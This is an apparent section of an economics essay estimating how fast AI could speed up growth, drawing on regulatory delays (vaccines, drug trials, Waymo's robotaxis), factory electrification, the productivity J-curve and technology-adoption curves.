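If the average wait between using materials and finishing the factory is six months, machines ten times as productive make the economy double only four times as fast. Builders use materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Binder thinks robots working day and night might build one in only three to six months.

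*The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that energy production could double within about four years of full automation, but not within two. The first doubling would be slow because the present economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods for rapid growth. The second would take roughly half as long.

### Energy, materials, money and capable robots

Energy is a more serious constraint than metal. Binder calculates that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so the cost of extracting copper and nickel could double or triple without slowing growth much. Oil is scarcer, and building enough industrial plant for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

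Readers of Binder's calculations have suggested that advanced chips would run short first, because chip-making is very complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so investors could afford to expand production early. This reply addresses the cost of expansion better than the time it would take. Binder also accepts that because the tables group many products together, they could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

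The calculations also assume that the machines' owners keep reinvesting, but they might prefer to consume more, or doubt that anyone will buy so many goods. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to keep investment high. In the early years, though, investors would bid against each other for the same machinery and builders, and the prices of physical goods would rise.

Everything after the first phase depends on robots that can do nearly all physical work, and most humanoids can't yet do much that is useful. Binder argues that the missing part is control, because people have done skilled work with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. An AI that could do every remote job could therefore operate such machines. A few tasks might still need people, but if those were one task in 20 and all the displaced workers could move to them, production could grow 20-fold before it needed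 more workers.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who posted it on an online forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. Binder thinks a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for guessing the calendar year, but four years to double energy production is a substantial delay when counted from the arrival of such AI.

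## Testing, permits and regulation

A company may need a permit to build a factory and approval to sell what the factory makes. In the imaginary example, approval took three of the 36 years, and AI could speed up half of that time. No single figure fits all real products. A phone app may need no approval, while a drug company can spend much longer testing a medicine on patients than designing it.

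### Where regulatory time goes

Before it applies, a company has to prepare evidence by designing tests, finding volunteers, collecting the results and writing them up. Much of this is skilled office work that AI could do quickly, although people still have to agree to take part.

Regulators often require a period of observation too, such as a year of treatment or some number of miles on the road. This observation accounts for most of the minimum time. An early sign that predicts the later result could shorten it, but researchers have to follow some people for the full period before they can rely on the sign, unless old records already cover enough patients.

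Official review consists of reading, checking and asking questions. AI can do much of the reading, but the law may give the public a fixed number of weeks to comment, and an official must still take responsibility for the decision.

Applications can spend far longer in a queue than under review. Suppose an office handles one application at a time and can get through 100 a year. If applications arrive at random and vary in difficulty, queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average time from filing to decision, in years:

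*average time* = 1 / (*capacity* − *arrivals*)

With 99 applications a year, each spends an average of a year at the office, even though the work on it takes less than four days. If AI raised the office's capacity from 100 to 110 applications a year, the average would fall to 33 days. But applicants can use AI too, and if easier paperwork raised the number of applications above 110 a year, the queue would keep growing.

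Political and legal obstacles, such as the European rules that held back the gas turbine, are the hardest part to predict. AI can draft a legal brief overnight, but courts and legislatures set their own schedules. AI also makes an objection as easy to write as an application, so disputes might take longer.

### Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

Vaccines normally take a decade or more to develop, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, yet at least ten Covid-19 vaccines, including one from the American company Moderna, had some form of authorisation by the end of 2020. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, that Moderna and US government scientists settled on the vaccine's sequence two days later, and that the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

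The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Moderna's vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, a week after it authorised one from Pfizer and BioNTech.

| Period in 2020 | Main activity for Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | Choosing the vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| 13 January to 16 March | Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 63 |
| 16 March to 27 July | Early trials of safety, dose and immune response | 133 |
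| 27 July to 30 November | Main trial, with about 30,000 volunteers | 126 |
| 30 November to 18 December | Official review of the application | 18 |
| **Total** | | **342** |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. AI might also have taken years off the earlier work on related viruses that identified the spike protein as the target. Once the epidemic had begun, though, trials in people took three-quarters of the time.

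Much of the speed came from overlapping stages of the work. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the US government's vaccine programme, describes companies combining trial phases or running them at the same time and starting large-scale manufacturing before the trials finished. The FDA advised on trial design and reviewed results as they became available.

Companies rarely manufacture a vaccine in bulk before they know it works, since a failed trial would make the doses worthless. In 2020, taxpayers took on much of that risk. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that the US government spent more than $18 billion on development and on buying hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Moderna received $955 million of US money for its trials, according to *Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process*. Pfizer and BioNTech took no US money for development, but they received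 $445 million from the German government and a US order for doses that was conditional on the vaccine's success.

The money did not remove the observation periods. Volunteers in Moderna's trial received two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second dose. A typical volunteer therefore needed about three months of observation, which was most of the 126 days. Faster recruitment and analysis could have shortened only the remaining five weeks or so.

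The trial also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. Suppose 15,000 people receive a placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month. That gives 75 cases a month, so a trial that needs 150 cases takes two months. Twice as many volunteers would halve this wait, but the safety observation would still take three months.

### Rentosertib and the speed of traffic

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to design the drug rentosertib and to choose the protein it blocks. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and has not been declared an emergency. In September 2026, the company gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

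Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company has produced a candidate drug from scratch in as little as nine months. After that, he told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's schedule, which ends with approval in September 2030. The last column below is an invented example of what AI might achieve without changing the length of treatment.

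| Step | Planned months | Months with much faster support work |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | 26 | 6 |
| Treating the last patient for a year and analysing the results | 13 | 12 |
| Preparing the application | 3 | 0 |
| Official review | 6 | 2 |
| **Total** | **48** | **20** |

Recruitment takes more than half of the planned time. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics, so each has to enrol only one patient every four months. AI could search medical records for suitable patients and do the paperwork to open more sites. But the disease is uncommon, other trials may be recruiting the same patients, and each person has to accept the chance of getting a placebo.

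The year of treatment would then make up 60% of the shorter schedule. In an earlier Insilico trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). A 12-week Phase 3 trial would save another nine months, but it could not show whether the benefit lasts or whether side effects appear later.

Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, so many people diagnosed in September 2026 will die before the planned approval date, even if the drug works.

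The schedule also holds only if rentosertib succeeds. If it fails, the next candidate will have to go through its own early trials before reaching this stage. An AI that chose better drugs could therefore save more time than one that ran each trial faster.

### Regulators that use AI

The FDA has tried to shorten its own part of the process. In June 2025, it gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. CNN reported the next month that employees had caught Elsa citing studies that did not exist. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if reviewers have to check every reference, they lose some of the time the software saves.

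The agency also announced vouchers for selected drugs, promising a decision in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The first approval, in December 2025, met that target. The product was an old antibiotic that a company wanted to make in the United States, so this is weak evidence of how quickly officials could judge a new kind of medicine. The vouchers also don't show what AI contributed, because they give applications priority and a dedicated team as well.

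For a drug like rentosertib, even a perfect result would cut review from six months to two, taking only four months off a four-year schedule. Changing the evidence regulators require could save more time. In April 2025, the FDA said it would phase out animal tests for some drugs, starting with antibodies, and accept computer models and tests on human cells in their place. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study the barriers to such computer-based testing and ways to redesign regulators.

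### Driverless cars and proof by use

A regulator can also allow a product into use gradually and judge it by the results. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Part of the delay came from engineering, since the early cars could not drive well enough for any regulator to approve them.

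Companies cannot easily prove that such cars are safe before releasing them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has a death rate of *λ* per mile, the chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is:

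*P*(no deaths) = exp(−*λ* × *n*)

At the human fatality rate, the chance of driving without a death falls to 5% after 275 million miles, the figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers by this measure. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

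A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Ten thousand cars could do it in less than seven weeks, because miles, unlike a year of treatment, can accumulate in parallel. But a city would first have to accept ten thousand unproven cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe in advance.

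Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The reduction for crashes with serious injuries was 95%.

Outside researchers have found something similar over a shorter distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. The second reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little,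 its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

Despite this record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure south of San Francisco the week before, and another had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

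Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. However, its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't show how safe its cars are there. An average also doesn't measure the risk of one particular danger, in this case a car entering a closed lane where people are working.

The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The new order will stay in force until the company shows it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). If AI did the engineering, it could write a fix in hours and test it in thousands of simulated construction zones, but officials have good reason to want evidence from real construction zones because an earlier fix failed.

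People also disagree about what evidence should count. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, wants driverless cars judged on data from millions of miles rather than on isolated incidents, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so some of those miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. He thinks driverless cars will have to be many times safer than human drivers before they can expand widely. If the public agrees with him, cars that are only as safe as human drivers would still face a delay.

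Some of the delay in judging safety comes from poor records. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, then decide for each crash whether an ordinary driver would have reported it to the police. AI could do this almost as soon as the reports arrived. But it could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because the law does not require them to disclose how many miles they drive.

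### Local consent

A new technology may also need the agreement of people who will never buy it. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC for that count. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. It lists electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' complaints.

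AI could help with some of these complaints by designing a cooling system that uses less water or finding a site further from houses. A developer could also offer to pay for new power lines so that local bills don't rise. But residents may not want the building on any terms, and more research would not change that.

The votes took place in a few communities, and a developer refused by one town can look for another before starting construction, which takes years. But each refusal causes delay, and the towns that approve may lack a good power supply. Fewer data centres would also mean less AI to speed up the other stages.

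### Whether rules give way

Critics of rapid-change forecasts often expect regulation to keep limiting the pace of change despite AI, and many think it should. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organisations, and that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that this limit might fail if a few companies or lightly regulated countries move first and outcompete the cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

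In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the United States and China see advanced AI as vital to their economies and security, so they create special economic zones exempt from some of the rules that would slow it down. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish describes a debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, and expects businesses and governments to get past some of the barriers because so much money and power will be at stake.

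The vaccines of 2020 support part of this argument. When delay became very harmful, governments took on the financial risk and officials reviewed Moderna's application in 18 days, but they still required trials with months of follow-up. The pressure to move quickly removed delays that protected budgets and office routines much more readily than delays needed to learn about safety.

Pressure had less effect in November 2026. Voters turned down data centres even though American politicians and companies had spent years presenting AI as a race with China. California restricted a company based in the state that had a strong safety record. A resident who gets noise and higher bills from a data centre has less reason to accept it than a patient has to accept a cure. People could still change their minds if the benefits become much larger and easier to see.

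Special zones would also help some technologies more than others. A government could let robots build factories in a zone without the usual planning hearings, and the factories could then sell their products everywhere. A medicine from the same zone would still need approval in each country where patients wanted it, and a driverless car trained on the zone's empty roads would still have to handle roadworks in San Francisco.

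Kapoor and colleagues now criticise both the belief that superintelligent AI will remove such barriers and the habit of defending every existing rule. They cite bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to driverless cars as examples of rules and attitudes that hold back useful technology. How long regulation takes is therefore partly a political choice, so forecasters can rely on its past length less than they could on that of a chemical reaction.

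Shortening the wait can also cause harm. *Lab vs. Life* quotes an example from Narayanan and Kapoor. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. More computing power at Epic would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because the first tests did not represent the conditions in which the tool failed.

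Even a delay that seems idle can be useful. In September 1960, the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better safety data. Late in 1961, while the application was still pending, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. A faster review might have approved thalidomide before anyone made the connection, unless the reviewer, human or AI, had insisted on tests in pregnancy first.

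## Complementary investment and reorganisation

A product that works, costs little and has official approval may still not be profitable for its buyers until they change other things as well. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electric current. Better lighting made work easier and safer without much other change. The dynamo made a new kind of factory possible, but someone had to design that factory, pay for it and teach people to work in it.

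The economist Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At the time, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and David pointed out that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

### From one long shaft to a motor for each machine

In a typical steam-powered factory of the 1880s, a single engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Leather belts carried power to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

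Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Early buyers only swapped the steam engine for a large motor, and in some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers switched to *group drive*, in which each group of machines ran off a short shaft turned by its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one workshop while the others kept running, and could put workshops in separate wings that a central shaft would have had trouble reaching.

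Giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called *unit drive*, eliminated the shafts. Managers could rearrange the machines, and overhead cranes could move materials through the space that belts had filled. Factory buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer held up heavy shafting, and they were more likely to have a single storey.

Saving energy was a minor benefit of electrifying factories. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs. The larger gain came from rearranging the work. In 1901, the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so they may overstate what a typical factory would have gained.

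The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with output per hour rebased to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds the same break in output per combined unit of labour and capital. By that measure, productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. It accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions in a few of them.

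Higher wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the acceleration in manufacturing productivity across industries. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to organise work efficiently. David's 1990 article estimates that growth in electric motor capacity can account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

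### What took forty years

About forty years passed between the first factory motor and the surge in productivity. Engineers spent part of that time working out the new design. During the 1890s, most advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, for all but the largest machines. Their reasoning was sound, because a motor that serves one machine must handle that machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only has to handle the average load of its group. Unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as shared motors did. By 1904, most observers expected unit drive to prevail for nearly all large tools.

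It took engineers about twenty years to agree on how factory design would develop. An AI that could compare thousands of factory layouts might have shortened this by many years, although engineers spent some of that time inventing better motors. Factory owners also had to understand the benefits. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests they may have struggled to imagine how much else needed to change.

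Factories still had to be rebuilt after the engineers agreed, and at least fifteen more years passed before productivity took off. Machine tools were one obstacle because they were designed to be driven by belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive, and a textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend. AI could have redesigned the lathes quickly, but toolmakers would still have had to build them and factories would have had to buy them.

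Factories also needed cheap power. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity bought from utilities, which had built large power stations with steam turbines and connected them over long distances. David and Wright argue that electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when the price of this power fell substantially. They attribute the improvement partly to political changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns.

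Training was a smaller problem, or at least one that companies could solve with money. Installing motors did not automatically benefit manufacturers, so Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend them motors and provide engineering and installation for free. AI could do most of those engineers' work, except the installation.

David and Wright attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old factories that still worked and that their owners could not profitably replace. A few owners kept driving line shafts with electric motors until the 1960s. Utilities had more success with firms that were putting up new buildings.

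These obstacles overlapped, so nobody can divide the forty years between them. If AI had produced the ideal factory design in 1885, a factory owner would still have lacked suitable machine tools and cheap power. But a proven design would have given toolmakers and utilities a reason to expand sooner. In the earlier calculations, AI compressed half of the hypothetical technology's last ten years. Electrification makes that fraction plausible if AI also designs the tools, plans the power network and trains the staff, but the fraction would be too high for an AI that only does research.

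### When it pays to replace something that still works

The wait for old equipment to wear out depends on how much better the new equipment is, so it does not set a fixed minimum delay. Suppose an old factory can make a product for $80 in wages, materials and power. A new factory could make it for $65, but would need another $25 to repay the cost of construction, for a total of $90. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so it makes sense to keep using it until it needs replacing.

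Now suppose a better design lowers the new factory's running cost to $50. The total is then $75, so the owner would gain by replacing the old factory immediately. AI could make immediate replacement worthwhile by improving the design or by making construction cheaper. Small improvements to a product would still not be adopted until the next replacement, even if AI produced many of them.

New designs also spread faster when an industry is growing. If factories last 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners replace them only when they wear out, half of all capacity will use a new design after 20 years. If the industry also expands by 4% a year and every additional factory uses the new design, it will reach half of capacity in about ten years.

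### The productivity J-curve

Even after a firm decides to reorganise, its measured productivity may fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and collect new data. These are investments, like buying a machine, but accountants and national statisticians mostly do not record them as such, so they count the hours spent on this work but not what it produces.

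Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the production process instead of making goods. The new process then raises output by a fifth.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the process | Recorded output | Output including the redesign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10m | $10m |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9m | $10m |
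| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9m | $10m |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $12m | $12m |

Recorded output per worker falls by 10% and then jumps by a third, roughly forming a J on a graph. In the first two years, the statistics leave out $1 million a year of useful work. From the third year, they slightly overstate the firm's productivity, because the firm seems to produce more with the same people and machines when it is also using an unrecorded $2 million asset.

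Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the missing assets connected with computer hardware and software would make the level of American productivity in 2017 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve weakens one kind of evidence for long lags, since firms may be doing a great deal of preparation while measured productivity stays flat. But a dip by itself is no evidence that a rise will follow, because a firm whose expensive reorganisation is going to fail has the same figures for years 1 and 2 as the firm in the table.

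AI could make the dip shorter and shallower. If it did nine-tenths of the redesign, the firm would need two worker-years instead of 20. The firm could then finish within a year, with recorded output of $9.8 million, and move to the new process a year earlier. The saving would be much smaller if employees spent most of the 20 worker-years practising the new process.

### What firms report about AI

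So far, the gains from using AI are clearer for single tasks than for whole firms. Baily and colleagues cite field studies in which generative AI made call-centre staff 14% more productive and helped programmers finish tasks almost 56% faster. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) found something close to a J-curve among American manufacturers, using Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of firms from 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell by an average of 1.33 percentage points after firms adopted AI, and older firms lost the most. Some of them had abandoned management practices that used to work well, which accounted for nearly a third of their losses. Early adopters later tended to grow faster than their competitors. The data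 mostly concern industrial AI from before ChatGPT, such as systems that inspect parts with cameras, so they are better evidence about reorganisation than about what current AI can do.

The broadest survey is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which was conducted with central banks and covered senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, according to Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026). The executives expected a further gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25%.

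Light use could explain these small effects without any J-curve. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled their working speed during those hours, they would get less than 4% more done in a 40-hour week.

Other surveys give higher figures. Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks regularly survey finance executives, and the *AI Survey Appendix* reports an average productivity gain from AI investment of 1.8% in 2025, with 3.0% expected for 2026. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports that British firms told the Bank of England AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years. All these figures are executives' own estimates, and few firms can know what they would have produced without AI.

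Comparing firms or industries that use AI with those that don't has a different weakness, because higher productivity may lead to AI adoption as well as result from it. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. That makes it harder to tell what causes the correlation between AI adoption and labour productivity in Europe that Colajanni (2026) finds in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, especially where companies use AI to recognise images or automate processes.

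### Whether the rise has begun

National figures are even harder to interpret. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that American productivity was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve after its growth doubled in 2025. However, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small, and that the recent improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

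In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, separates the effect of building AI from the effect of using it. He uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building and equipping data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that three-quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to domestic output. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more.

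Neither figure includes any gain from people working more productively with AI. Furman believes these gains have begun but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". The 0.6% is therefore neither evidence that AI has already transformed work nor an estimate of how much it eventually will.

In a July interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman divided firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they employ people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far. Most have hardly adopted it. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and are gaining a great deal. If this is right, the national average is a poor guide to what AI can do for a firm that has finished reorganising.

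### How much reorganising AI needs

The simplest way to use AI is to give it a job that an employee does now and leave everything else alone. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor made the same kind of change and gained very little. AI could save more, because wages are a much larger share of costs than coal was. Suppose a company spends 60% of its budget on office staff. If AI did half of their work for a tenth of the price, total costs would fall by 27% without any reorganisation.

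Redesigning the work could bring further gains, and AI could do much of the redesign. It could read a company's records to find where orders get stuck, write the software that connects old databases to new ones, and train each employee individually. Companies now pay consultants and programmers a great deal for such work and often wait months for it.

AI would still need information that nobody has written down. A clerk may know that one important customer always sends the wrong form, and would have to tell the AI. Some tests also take time. A company that closes its accounts once a month can test a new closing procedure live only twelve times a year, although rerunning old accounts first would reveal many of the faults.

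A new firm can avoid some of this because it has no old factory to write off and no established routines to change. During electrification, small manufacturers that had rented space and shaft power in large buildings were sometimes the main source of new demand for utility power. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI.

New firms can also change the calculation for old ones. In the factory example, the old factory spends $80 to make each product, so a newcomer could undercut it with costs of $75 but not $90. If undercut, the old factory may have to close while its machines are still in good order. This would probably happen fastest in businesses such as accounting, where AI could do most of the work from the first day. A new railway or hospital would still need land, buildings, permits and a lot of money, however well AI ran it.

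### Automating the telephone exchange

The American telephone company AT&T shows how long reorganisation can take when one function connects to everything else in a firm. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied this case in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021). Operators, who connected calls by hand, once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. Inventors had developed an automatic switch by about 1890, but AT&T began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and finished in 1978.

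The switch could connect two lines, but the telephone system relied on operators to help callers who didn't know a number and to keep billing records. Before a machine could take over, customers needed dial telephones and had to learn to use them. AT&T also needed new numbers, directories and billing methods. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that automation began only after the company had adapted both the technology and its own organisation.

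After that, the size of each local market determined when automation saved money. A city with ten exchanges has 45 pairs to connect, while a city with 20 has 190, so connecting calls by hand became much harder as cities grew. In small towns, a few operators remained cheaper than the new equipment for decades. Independent telephone companies had installed automatic exchanges years before AT&T did, which fits the idea that firms with less to change can adopt new technology sooner.

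AI doing the engineering could have shortened the first thirty years by designing the switch, numbering and billing as one system. It would have had less effect on the next sixty, unless it had also made the equipment much cheaper. Today's AI can also talk to customers, so a company could replace operators with it without giving every customer a new telephone. This fits Patel's argument that human-like AI would enter firms easily.

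### Shortages of money and conflicts of interest

Reorganisation also needs money, and investment in AI competes for it. Furman reports that US private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year, after adjusting for costs. Higher interest rates are one likely reason. Brainard (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy* that AI's demand for capital makes borrowing more expensive and crowds out investment in other industries. The New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), adds that the data-centre construction boom has raised the price of components such as memory chips.

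Competition with data centres for workers and equipment could slow the spread of AI's discoveries. A manufacturer may have an excellent AI-written plan for a new production line but be outbid by a data centre developer for electricians and transformers. The shortage should ease if AI raises incomes, since people would then have more to invest, but incomes would rise only after the first round of spending.

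Employees may also lose from a change that would benefit the firm's owner. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (David Atkin and colleagues, 2017) tested this with football manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers gave some firms a new cutting tool that wasted less material, but hardly any used it, even after more than a year. Most firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the tool slowed them down at first, so the cutters had a reason to tell their employers that it didn't work.

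In a second experiment, the researchers offered two workers at each selected firm, one cutter and one printer, about a month's pay if they could show the owner that the new tool worked. Significantly more of those firms adopted it. The payment was tiny compared with what a firm could save, so the owners could have offered it themselves if they had understood the problem.

An AI adviser might have noticed that the cutters' pay discouraged them from using the tool, or measured the savings without relying on their reports. Its task would be harder in an office where the change threatens people's jobs as well as a few weeks' earnings. The staff who best know how the work is done would have good reason to withhold that knowledge from a system that may replace them, and a bonus of one month's pay would probably not persuade them to share it.

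## Adoption, and whether AI can do the adopting

Most of the football manufacturers in Sialkot didn't use a better cutting tool after they received it. Adoption can take a long time even when a technology works and the buyer has the money and equipment to use it. Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, which can be used to measure this delay.

### The adoption curve

The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

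*F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by year *t*, *m* is the year when that share reaches half, and *k* determines how steeply the curve rises. The share is 10% when exp(−*k*(*t* − *m*)) equals 9, which is ln(9)/*k*, or about 2.2/*k*, years before the midpoint. It reaches 90% the same number of years after the midpoint, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*k* years. If *k* is 0.22, the rise takes 20 years, and doubling *k* to 0.44 halves the time to ten.

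On this curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows at a constant rate, about 25% a year when *k* is 0.22. At that rate, adoption takes 11 years to rise from 1% to 10%, so a technology can spread steadily for a decade while most people hardly notice it.

*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri) collects earlier estimates of how long technologies took to go from 10% to 90% adoption. The last column below gives the value of *k* each estimate implies.

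| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Steam locomotives | 54 | 0.08 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | 0.18 |
| Most of a set of 265 innovations | 15–30 | 0.15–0.29 |
| A set of 21 innovations | 15 | 0.29 |
| Hybrid corn | 4–12 | 0.37–1.10 |

Hybrid corn spread quickly partly because a farmer could try it by planting different seed in one field, whereas a railway that wanted diesel locomotives had to buy expensive machines and scrap steam locomotives that still ran.

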